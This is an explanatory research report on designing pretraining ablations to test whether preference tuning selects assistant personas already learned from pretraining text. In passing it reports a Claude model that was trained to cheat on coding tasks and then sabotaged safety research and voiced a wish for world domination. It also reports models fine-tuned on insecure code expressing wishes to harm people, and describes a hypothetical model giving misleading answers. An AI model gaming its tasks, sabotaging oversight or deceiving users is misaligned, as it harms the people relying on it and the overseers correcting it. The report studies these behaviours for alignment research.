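# Controlled pretraining experiments on whether preference tuning selects characters the model already learned

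## The question and the experiment in outline

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into a chatbot by training it a second time to answer questions and carry out requests as a helpful assistant would. The assistant is polite, well informed and eager to help, but it refuses some requests. Researchers disagree about where this character comes from. The model may have learned it from its training text, as one of many characters it can imitate, in which case the second round of training only selected it. The second round may instead bring out skills that belong to no particular character. Or it may build the assistant's dispositions from general language ability, with no ready-made character to select.

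If an assistant's character comes from its pretraining text, developers can improve the assistant by editing that text, and an unpleasant character in the text may reappear in the assistant. If the character comes from preference tuning, most of that editing is wasted effort. A direct test would pretrain several small models on collections of text that differ in only one respect, such as whether they contain dialogue, assistant-like writing, or distinct characters, and then give every model the same preference tuning.

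### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training starts with a very large body of text, including web pages, books, forum threads, and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, a base model may write an answer or more questions, because pages that contain one question often contain several.

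Developers then tune the base model, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue training it on example prompts paired with the responses they want. In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse. Some developers do this by reinforcement learning with a separate scoring model, while others use a direct method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the marked pairs.

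Tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. Their preference stage used 270,000 pairs, and the supervised stage before it used roughly 4 billion tokens from 2.15 million conversations, less than 1% of what the model had already processed. That ratio is one reason many researchers suspect that the model had learned most of the assistant character before tuning. The ratio does not prove this, because a small amount of training aimed at one narrow behaviour can change that behaviour a great deal.

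### The selection account

A base model can play an assistant before any tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Before each new request they placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI, and the model continued in the same way. Two of the researchers had written the conversations quickly, without tuning them to any test. None of the 14 showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. In the vocabulary of the experiment, caution about harm was an untrained trait, one that the examples did not show but that appeared along with the traits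 they did show.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a reason why this might happen. Writers have beliefs and aims, so a model that predicts their text well should learn to infer what sort of author wrote it. Andreas built a toy case, an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, without author labels, and trained a small network on them. By the fifth token of an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for the first kind of author made the network write that author's propositions 89% of the time. This required no retraining because the network had already learned to represent that kind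 of author. Real corpora have millions of authors who do not sort into three clean types, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how much of a modern assistant it explains.

In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators. In this view, the model is like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its output are like objects that move according to those laws. The model is distinct from all of its characters and can produce ones with opposite goals.

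Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, drew these strands together in February 2026 and claimed no originality for the idea. Their word for a character is persona, which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Somebody who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends still has one persona, provided the values underneath stay put. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and this includes many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Tuning updates the distribution. When developers train on a prompt x with the response y, hypotheses under which the assistant would have answered y gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols, for a hypothesis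 h,

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × p(y | x, h).

This is Bayes' rule, with the tuning examples as evidence. Suppose a helpful persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example is ten times as likely under that persona as under its rivals. After three examples, the odds are even. A persona that starts at zero probability stays there however many examples follow, so removing text from the corpus is an interesting test.

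Marks and colleagues say that tuning leaves a distribution over personas rather than a single, fixed one. The conversation keeps shifting that distribution, so a long prompt full of examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can produce an assistant that obeys them. They also allow that tuning can teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and the model learns during tuning that the assistant knows it. They do not claim that the persona explains everything an AI assistant does. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the post, raises two main doubts: whether tuning also gives models goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will hold under much heavier tuning.

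These qualifications are honest, but they make the account hard to refute. A skill with no precedent in the corpus counts as something the assistant character has learned, and a bizarre answer counts as a poor portrayal of that character. An experiment therefore needs to test a narrower claim, that tuning raises the weight of a persona the model already learned in pretraining and so also brings out traits of that persona that the tuning data never mention.

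### The elicitation account

Someone can agree that nearly everything comes from pretraining and still see no need for characters. The best-known statement of this view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while the later stage teaches it which of many possible formats to use with a user. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for the later stage.

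Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference tuning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. The tuned model could hold a coherent multi-turn conversation even though its fine-tuning set contained none, and adding 30 hand-written dialogues dramatically improved this ability.

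The comparison models are long out of date, and later evidence on the hypothesis is mixed. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the supporting evidence into three kinds, which show that a model can be adapted with a few examples, with changes to a few parameters, or with a good prompt and no change to the model. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps rising as developers add tuning data, which would be surprising if tuning only set the format. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, part of the disagreement arises because nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities"; they propose to measure instead how much information it takes to adapt a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some of the models it examined, tuning left the representation of a text intact but reduced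 the information available at the point where the model gives its answer, so the hypothesis held for one part of the model and failed for another.

LIMA does not separate elicitation from selection. Zhou and colleagues chose varied prompts but kept the responses in one uniform style, that of a helpful AI assistant. The thousand examples can be read as demonstrations of a format, as elicitation suggests, or as evidence about one speaker, as selection suggests. The two accounts differ only over traits that the examples leave out, such as willingness to tell a friend a hard truth, which would be part of a character but not of a format.

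### The construction account

The third possibility is that pretraining supplies grammar, facts and general competence, and tuning supplies the dispositions. This view seems to have no founding paper comparable to LIMA. More often, researchers assume it in practice. Tice and colleagues observe that by concentrating on tuning, the field assumes that pretraining yields "a relatively neutral substrate" which later stages shape. They think this assumption is wrong, but there is a respectable case for it.

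Goal-directed behaviour can arise without any characters to draw on. Networks that started from random parameters and played only against themselves reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues accept this, and cite work in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch when trained on them. Developers also want the assistant to be comfortable with being switched off, to work alongside copies of itself and to manage without lasting memory, and few characters in books or on forums have anything like these traits. Some of the assistant's behaviour is also unlike anyone's. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that it was, answered that it was not, and then retracted the answer. Marks and colleagues read this as a model trying to play a part and doing it badly. A constructionist can reply that the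 model wasn't playing a part and that tuning had simply left it with a habit of answering "no".

The growth of tuning also increasingly favours construction, because a very long tuning run has more room than a short one to replace what it inherits from the base model. Anthropic notes that the scale of tuning rose substantially during 2025 and expects the trend to continue.

Some accounts combine construction and selection. One response to *the void 1* (2025), an essay on the assistant character, takes the essay's core insight to be that the character started out highly underspecified and that the gaps were partly filled from what people say about language models. This describes construction at first and something close to selection afterwards. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as tuning that makes behaviour the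 base model can already reach more reliable, and creation as tuning that extends what the model can reach. Both can improve a model's score, so a better score after tuning can't be used to tell which happened.

### Why finished models leave the question open

Much of the evidence from existing models seems to favour selection. Anthropic found that training a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, this wider misbehaviour did not appear. This makes sense if the model infers what sort of person cheats unasked. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Pushing the activity along one of these directions makes the model show more of that trait.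 Vectors extracted from early in pretraining still steered the same traits after tuning, so the paper concludes that tuning strengthens or weakens a persona that was already there.

Other findings look more like construction than selection. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and tuned models match human behaviour. The base model matched it better in almost every direct comparison, though by small margins on average, and the gap widened across generations of the Qwen models. These results fit both construction and selection. Tuning might be expected to improve the match if it selected a human-like persona, but a helpful, tireless expert is not a typical human, so selecting that persona would make the model match the average person less well.

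All of this work has the same problem. The corpus behind a finished model mixes interviews, novels, advice columns, technical help forums, films about murderous computers, essays on AI safety and, by now, the output of earlier chatbots. Tice and colleagues' blocklist for AI-related content flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. If an assistant trained on such a mixture is patient and courteous, it may have learned these traits from the help forums, from the earlier chatbots or only from the tuning data. Snapshots saved partway through training show when a trait direction formed, but not which text produced it or whether the assistant would have come out differently without that text. Answering those questions requires training a model with the text removed.

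### The experiment

The experiment is a pretraining ablation, which means training a model from scratch with one kind of text missing and everything else as equal as possible. The experimenters make several versions, called arms, of one open corpus. One arm keeps the full mixture. Others each lose either dialogue, assistant-like text such as question-and-answer pages, or writing with strong characters, and ordinary text fills the gap so that every arm has the same number of tokens. Another arm gains a character whose traits the experimenters know because they invented them. They train the same small architecture on each arm with the same settings, more than once if the budget allows, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance. They then tune every base model on the same SFT examples and preference pairs, and compare how much tuning each arm needs to reach a set level of helpful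 behaviour and which character emerges, judged mainly on untrained traits. If selection is right, the missing character should take a lot of tuning to replace. If elicitation is right, only missing skills or formats should. If construction is right, the arms should differ little.

Researchers have already run substantial parts of this experiment. The closest study is by Tice and colleagues, who trained one model on unfiltered text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. All four then went through identical SFT and DPO. Before tuning, on questions about what an AI assistant would do in a high-stakes situation, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with extra good examples 9%. After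 tuning, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9% for the model with good examples and 34% for the unfiltered model. This gap is hard to reconcile with a neutral substrate. The results are also hard to explain with a simple version of selection, because the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better after tuning than the unfiltered model. The study's error bars reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, not across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

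Minder and colleagues ran the half of the design that adds a character to pretraining. They inserted short first-person moral reflections, written in one persona, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 500 billion tokens. All arms then received the same SFT, with no preference tuning. Models trained on the persona from the start ranked their values differently from the others and chose better in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. However, the setup made selection much easier, because the special assistant marker that preceded every reflection in pretraining also introduced the assistant's turns later. The marker labeled the persona, so the model did not have to find it among thousands of others.

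Both studies changed either text about AI or text written for the experiment. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run that broadly removes dialogue or text depicting characters and then gives every arm the same preference tuning. There is even less evidence on how much tuning a model needs. Both studies' main comparisons hold the amount of tuning fixed and look at how the models behave afterwards, so they don't show whether a model pretrained on data with nothing like an assistant in it would need about the same number of examples to become one, or ten times as many.

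## What each account predicts

The selection account, written out as arithmetic, implies that if experimenters deleted 99.9% of the text depicting helpful, knowledgeable characters before pretraining a model, the model would need only slightly more tuning than usual to behave like an assistant. Most people would expect it to need far more. Experimenters have to work out such predictions before the first run, because almost any result can look natural in hindsight.

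### The selection account as arithmetic

Take two personas that a base model can imitate. Persona A is the helpful assistant the developers want. Persona B is a know-all who answers questions but enjoys belittling whoever asked. The odds of A over B are the weight of A divided by the weight of B, and by Bayes' rule each training example multiplies those odds by a ratio:

odds after the example = odds before × p(example | A) / p(example | B).

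When the example is a preference pair, p(example | A) is the probability that a character like A would favour the response marked as better. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2 the unit of evidence is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds. If the pairs are independent and each contributes k bits on average, then after n pairs

log₂(odds) = log₂(prior odds) + n × k,

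and the number of pairs needed to reach a target is

n = [log₂(target odds) − log₂(prior odds)] / k.

The value of k depends on how well the pairs distinguish the two characters. If A would favour the marked response 75% of the time and B 70%, the ratio is 1.07 and the pair carries 0.1 bits. That is low, but in many real pairs the preference depends on accuracy or length and reveals little about character.

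Suppose k is 0.1 bits per pair and the target is odds of 99 to 1 in favor of A, which takes 6.6 bits to reach from even odds. If pretraining left A at odds of 1 to 1,000, tuning needs another 10 bits to bring it level with B, for a total of 16.6 bits, or about 166 pairs. If A started at 1 to 1,000,000, the total is 26.6 bits, or about 266 pairs. A thousandfold cut in the prior odds therefore adds about 100 pairs. If a persona's weight is proportional to its share of the text, a thousandfold cut in A's share has the same effect.

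A hundred pairs would be easy to miss among the 270,000 that Tice and colleagues used, especially since supervised fine-tuning had already supplied much evidence about the assistant's character. So if a team deleted nearly all the relevant text and saw no measurable rise in tuning effort, the result would not refute selection. A very large rise would be harder to explain, because the prior odds would have to be about 1 to 10⁴⁸ for the number of pairs needed to go up tenfold, from 166 to 1,660. If the rise were that large, it is more likely that the deletion also removed some skill the assistant needs.

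Untrained traits are a much better test. Suppose the helpful persona comes in two versions, a candid one that will tell a friend a hard truth and a flattering one that won't. The tuning pairs are all about cooking and computer code, and both versions would favour the same responses. Then k is zero between them, so n × k is zero for any n, and tuning leaves the odds of candid over flattering where pretraining set them. If the full corpus puts those odds at 10 to 1, the tuned assistant is candid 91% of the time. Cutting the candid character's text a thousandfold changes the odds to 1 to 100, so the assistant is candid 1% of the time. The same deletion adds 100 pairs to the tuning needed, but it almost eliminates the untrained trait.

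### Where gradient descent departs from the arithmetic

Gradient descent trains these models by making many small changes to their parameters. It doesn't apply Bayes' rule, so how closely the result matches the Bayesian calculation is an empirical question.

The match is good for prompts, where the parameters stay fixed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answering yes-or-no questions about itself. They also steered the model along each persona's direction, and treated steering as a change to the prior odds and examples as evidence. Their fitted formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit (correlation 0.98) and how many examples the persona needed to overtake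 the default at each steering strength (correlation 0.97). A pretraining ablation would test this same relationship by deleting text.

However, the evidence in that experiment grew more slowly than the number of examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, N examples contribute γN^(1−α), where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly returns diminish. If preference tuning behaved the same way with α at 0.5, and the model with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 still needed 166 pairs, the model with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would need about 425, compared with 266 under the simple formula.

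In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues proposed putting fine-tuning on the same scale, so that the log-odds of a persona are the prior plus shifts from fine-tuning and from the prompt. They filled the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as a birthplace near the German border. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten, its score for well-behaved answers to unrelated questions had fallen from 92 to 53 out of 100. None of the facts concerned ethics or politics, so the model had acquired, along with the persona, a trait that the examples never showed.

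Their fine-tuning results fit the arithmetic less well. An ideal Bayesian learns nothing from rereading a fact, but GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes of fine-tuning on the same 90 facts, and 99% after five. The extra passes also made the change harder to undo. Putting ordinary AI-assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost good behaviour after two passes, but only 14% after five. Each pass acted like fresh evidence, so every arm needs the same number of passes.

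Prompting also failed on some datasets. Up to 90 examples of archaic bird names in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only call up a coherent character that appears widely in the pretraining text. But Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names made a model answer as if it were the 19th century. Either fine-tuning gives the model much more evidence, or it can do something that prompting can't.

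Tuning might change the characters themselves as well as the odds between them. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this with small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. The training text came in equal amounts from five artificial sources, each a simple random process. They fitted a Bayesian formula to the way a model recognised a source from examples in its prompt, which let them estimate the model's prior for each source separately from how well it had learned that source. The fitted priors were roughly equal, like the sources' shares of the text. This slightly supports the assumption that weight follows share, though a test with unequal shares would have been more informative.

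Arora and colleagues then tuned the models on one source. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the priors sharply and left the models' knowledge of each source mostly intact, as selection requires. Larger models needed more tuning before their priors changed. DPO also changed how well the models predicted the favoured source, and with enough DPO the Bayesian formula fitted less well. This evidence suggests that selection describes light supervised tuning fairly well and heavy preference tuning less well. In a separate comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that tuning had lowered the prior on harmful behaviour but had not made it harder for examples in a prompt to bring that behaviour back.

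Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in that domain and in others, such as home repairs. After a probit transformation, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the rates in the trained and untrained domains fell close to a single straight line across all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. This would be expected if a single quantity, such as the weight the model gives to a reckless adviser character, drove both rates.

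But the slope changed when they updated only three of the network's layers. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, training the late layers spread less of it to other domains for the same rate of unsafe behaviour in the trained domain. The Bayesian formula has no term for layers, so it can't explain this difference. Excessive flattery, however, spread about equally whether they trained early or late layers. Experimenters should therefore update the same layers in every arm, and compare untrained traits only between models that show the trained behaviour equally strongly.

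Minder and colleagues got models with different values depending on whether they placed the same persona text early or late in pretraining, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence.

Predictions about direction and relative size are safer than the specific figures of 166 and 266, which shouldn't be treated as forecasts. A lower prior should increase the amount of tuning needed, but this increase should be far smaller than the cut in text. Traits that the tuning pairs don't address should change much more than the amount of tuning needed does.

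### A whole persona, fragments of many, or skills alone

The arithmetic assumes that all of a persona's traits gain or lose weight together. A looser version of selection lets traits be selected separately. Minder and colleagues describe tuning as shaping an assistant "from fragments of many speakers' personas". The assistant's patience might come from help forums, its caution from medical leaflets and its cheerfulness from advertising. Minder and colleagues worry that such a mixture may hold values nobody intended. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the changes made by tuning stay "roughly within the space of existing personas", which fits both versions.

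The two versions predict different things about a trait that the tuning data don't cover. Suppose 30% of all speakers in a corpus admit it when they don't know something, but 80% of patient explainers do. The tuning data reward patient explanation and contain no question that the model can't answer. If tuning selects a whole persona, the rate at which the assistant admits ignorance should rise from 30% towards the patient explainers' 80%. If tuning assembles fragments, it adjusts each trait separately, and the rate should stay near 30% because the data provide no evidence about admitting ignorance.

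Experimenters could sharpen this test by changing which traits occur together while keeping the total amount of each trait the same. They could rewrite the corpus so that patient explainers bluff and impatient ones admit ignorance, with the overall rate still at 30%. If tuning selects a whole persona, an assistant tuned to explain patiently would now bluff, whereas one built from separate traits would behave as before. Tuning may well do something in between and select small groups of traits, in which case the size of the change in behavior would show how large the groups are.

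Tuning could also produce a model that switches between whole personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might portray a knowledgeable character, Alice, who lies about the Olympics. Or it might portray Alice on most subjects and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies in that case, although the model's answer is misleading. An average honesty score would hide the switching, so experimenters need to check whether a trait is consistent across topics.

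The elicitation account predicts that a deletion will matter only if it removes a skill or a format. To distinguish this account from selection from fragments, experimenters can ask every tuned model to show the trait on request. If the models in all the arms can admit ignorance when told to but differ in how often they do so unprompted, they have the same skill but different dispositions. Experimenters have to settle the list of formats before the results come in, because a defender of elicitation could otherwise reply that admitting ignorance by default is one more format. If every default counts as a format, elicitation makes the same predictions as selection from fragments.

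The terms used in published papers can be misleading here. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports selection as defined in this report, although it concludes that tuning "elicits rather than installs personas". Its evidence is that persona directions persist through tuning and that DPO in particular weakens them.

### What each possible result would mean

The table compares an arm pretrained with some text removed against the arm pretrained on the full corpus. "Effort" means the amount of tuning needed to reach a set level of helpful behaviour. The entries assume that the deletion worked and that the arms have about the same general language ability.

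| Result | Selection | Elicitation | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effort, same outcome | Counts against it if the untrained traits were measured precisely. Equal effort alone is compatible with it. | Expected if the deleted text taught no needed skill or format. | Expected. |
| More effort, same outcome | Expected when the wanted persona became rarer and no rival with different untrained traits gained on it. The rise should be modest. | Expected if the deleted text taught a skill or format that tuning can replace. | A small rise is tolerable. A large one counts against it. |
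| Same trained behaviour, different untrained traits | Its most distinctive prediction. The traits should match those of the characters left in the corpus. | Counts against it if every arm can show the traits on request. | Counts against it if the difference follows the deleted text and recurs across repeated runs. |
| Failure to learn | Expected only if the persona and everything close to it are gone. | Expected on tasks that need a missing skill, and nowhere else. | Counts against it. |
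| Recovery when the text is restored | Expected even if the restored text shows the character at work on unrelated subjects. | Expected only if the restored text contains the missing skill or format. | Ordinary text should help just as much. |

The hardest result to interpret would be if the filtered and unfiltered models took equal effort to tune and reached equal outcomes, because helpful characters appear in many kinds of text. A filter that removes question-and-answer pages leaves patient teachers in novels and courteous librarians in memoirs, and tuning could select one of them. Researchers should confirm that the untuned model plays the deleted character badly when prompted before they treat a null result as evidence against selection.

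Failure to learn the character would also be less decisive than it seems. A persona with zero weight stays at zero only in the arithmetic. A real network assigns some probability to every string of text, and gradient descent can build behaviour that wasn't there before. If a model with no trace of the character became a normal assistant after ten times the usual tuning, then tuning would have constructed the character in that model, though models trained on a full corpus might work differently.

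Recovery experiments let researchers choose which text to restore. They could restore only stories in which the missing character looks after a garden or settles a family quarrel, without answering questions or following instructions. If the tuned assistant then regained its old manner, the return of a lost format or skill would not explain the recovery. A control arm trained on the same amount of ordinary text would test whether any extra training has the same effect.

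### Could the evidence have been read either way?

Much of the published evidence for selection consists of explanations for results that researchers already had. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that, for most of its examples, an equally plausible story could have explained the opposite result. The main example was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code then expresses a wish to harm people. On the selection account, insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. But the commenter said that secure code is hard to write and that most people who write insecure code mean well. If the model had stayed friendly, the selection account could have explained that too. Surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

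Marks replied that the training examples didn't look like honest mistakes, because the user asks for something ordinary and the response inserts a vulnerability for no apparent reason. Marks would not have taken a model that stayed friendly as strong evidence against the account, but said it would have been "insane" to take it as evidence in favour. On the bird names, Marks argued that people who use archaic names are surely more likely to be from the 19th century than the 21st. Marks also said that emergent misalignment was one of the things that had persuaded Marks and others in the first place, so it was not evidence picked afterwards to fit the post's conclusion.

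The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still argued that even suspicious code usually comes from someone careless, because careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones. The commenter added that Marks would have needed to record a prediction before seeing the result to rule out hindsight. Marks replied that malicious behaviour only has to become more common than it was in the same model before fine-tuning, and that it is still quite rare in these models.

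Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, but a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write each training example. The odds of malice are 1 to 500 after one example and about even after ten. If a careless programmer were instead twice as likely to write each example, the odds of malice would halve with each one. Base rates therefore matter for the first few examples but hardly at all after hundreds, when the result depends on which character makes the code more probable. Experimenters can estimate this before any fine-tuning by measuring the probability the base model assigns to the code after a description of each kind of author.

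Marks is more convincing about this dataset, since an unexplained vulnerability does suggest malice more strongly than an ordinary slip does. But the simple Bayesian model doesn't easily explain why malicious behaviour is rare after fine-tuning, because the best-fitting character should end up with nearly all the weight. The commenter is also right that an account hasn't been tested if someone applies it only after the result is known. Soligo (2025) acknowledged similar problems in slides for a talk on emergent misalignment, listing among the work's limitations that its proposed measures of how models generalise had not been validated for prediction, and that it made hypotheses about pretraining without running any pretraining experiments.

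Preregistration answers the complaint. Before they pretrain anything, the experimenters publish a dated document with their predictions, their measurements and the rules for interpreting them. It would name the characters they plan to delete and the untrained traits they expect to change, in which direction and by how much. For example, they might predict that after they delete candid helpers, candour on untrained topics will fall by at least 20 percentage points in each of three repeated runs, while helpfulness changes by no more than 2 points. The document should also rule out the after-the-fact explanations that make selection hard to refute. If the experimenters want to count a strange answer as a poor portrayal of the assistant, they must say beforehand how they will recognise a poor portrayal.

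Supporters of selection can also preregister an estimate of k, which would commit them to a prediction before anyone knows the result. To estimate k, they have the base model score both responses in each tuning pair, once after a description of the candid helper and once after a description of the flattering one. If the pairs favour neither character, selection predicts that tuning will leave candour at its pretrained level. If they favour the flatterer, it predicts that candour will fall during tuning in every arm.

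Even a preregistered experiment can't distinguish between the accounts if they all predict the same result. It would therefore help if supporters of each account filled in their own column of the table, so that the pretraining budget can go to experiments where the predictions differ.

### What would count against each account

It would count against selection if the untuned model could no longer play the deleted character, yet the tuned assistant had the same untrained traits as one trained on the full corpus. The measurements would have to be precise enough to rule out the change the experimenters had predicted. It would also count against selection if untrained traits changed in directions unrelated to the characters left in the corpus. Selection of a whole persona is a stronger claim and easier to refute. It fails if traits that appear together in the text do not appear together in the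 assistant, even if the result is still compatible with selection from fragments.

The elicitation account fails if the arms have the same skills and follow the same formats, but the assistants have different values on subjects that the tuning data never mention. The case against it would be strongest if restoring stories about a character to the pretraining data, with no instructions or answers in them, brought the character's values back.

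A difference in untrained traits would count against construction if it depended on which text was deleted and recurred across runs. If tuning builds dispositions from scratch, it could leave the traits it doesn't train to chance, so two models trained on the same corpus might differ as much as two trained on different ones. A single run per arm couldn't distinguish such chance differences from an inherited character. With several runs per arm, construction predicts as much variation within an arm as between arms, while selection predicts that assistants pretrained on the same characters will resemble one another.

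## Removing text from the corpus

All of these predictions assume that experimenters can remove one kind of text from a corpus and leave the rest intact. This is difficult because the kinds overlap. An advice column, for example, contains a conversation, a helpful answer and a strong personality, so deleting it removes three things that the rival accounts treat differently.

### Three kinds of text

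Text has a turn-taking format if two or more parties alternate, as in plays, interviews, chat logs and forum threads. Text has an assistant-like manner if a knowledgeable party answers someone's request, as in how-to articles and replies on technical help forums. Text is persona-bearing if it gives the reader a picture of a particular speaker, as in diaries, letters, memoirs, first-person blog posts and fiction with developed characters.

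These properties often occur separately. A play has turns and characters, but none of the characters may be helpful. A how-to article answers a request but has no turns and little personality. A diary has plenty of personality but usually has no turns and doesn't answer a request. Experimenters can label every document for each property to check whether enough text has only the one they want to remove.

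Removing all text with turn-taking from one arm takes out advice columns as well as plays, so that arm also loses some helpful answers. The experimenters could instead rewrite conversations as reported speech, which keeps what people said but removes the alternation between speakers. They would need a language model to rewrite millions of pages, though, and a chatbot would probably add its own helpful manner to all of them. To reduce the resulting difference between arms, they could have the same chatbot rewrite an equal amount of text in the other arms.

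Persona-bearing text is the hardest to remove, because most prose implies an author. Andreas argued that a model that predicts text well should learn to infer who wrote it, and this applies to an encyclopedia entry as much as to a diary. The implied author of an encyclopedia is well informed, impersonal and careful, and so resembles an AI assistant more than most diarists do. Suppose reference works and manuals make up 30% of a corpus. If the experimenters delete half the corpus, all of it diaries, novels and other persona-bearing documents, that share rises to 60%. If tuning selects characters the model already learned, a model trained on the remaining text might need less tuning to act as a polite expert than one trained on the full corpus. It should also lack traits that reference works seldom show, such as warmth or a willingness to disagree with a friend.

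*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered corpus training, in which a model is trained on a corpus with a grammatical construction removed and then tested on that construction. The models still generalised well from indirect evidence. A model may likewise be able to infer what a kind aunt would write, even if all letters from kind aunts were removed from its corpus.

It makes sense to remove personas in stages. The experimenters could rank documents by how much they reveal about the speaker, then train separate models without the top 10%, 30% and 50%. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as "the nearest available interpolation of voices" in its pretraining corpus. If they are right, the assistant's traits that preference tuning doesn't target should shift steadily as more voices are removed.

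### Finding the text

The simplest detector is a list of keywords. Tice and colleagues used one to remove discussion of AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", flagged a document on their own. Others, such as "robot", flagged it only alongside a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and they accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible. Keywords and punctuation would also find many scripts and chat logs, but they can't identify characters with strong personalities.

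Model-based labels can capture less obvious properties. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, where the format covers a page's style, intent and venue. It refined these categories by reviewing how a large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, classified sample pages. Such format labels would help find question-and-answer pages and transcripts. For personas, the experimenters would have to write their own definition and test it against human judgement.

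Running a large model over hundreds of billions of tokens costs too much, so researchers usually have it label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this to remove medical text. Their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and their token classifier had 0.89, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. When they flipped some of the labels at random, the first few extra errors weakened the filter a great deal. Filtering more aggressively made up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also removed more harmless text.

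Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches medicine. The same gap would exist here, since a novel with no quoted speech might still teach a model a good deal about how people talk to each other.

### Measuring misses and auditing for leaks

Tice and colleagues checked their blocklist against 529 documents they had labelled by hand. Of these, 230 showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They aimed for a list that caught all 230 and removed less than 10% of the training data. Because they designed the list to catch those documents, its success on them is a poor guide to how many others it missed. They also found many of the documents by searching for science-fiction terms, so the sample probably underrepresents stories without those terms.

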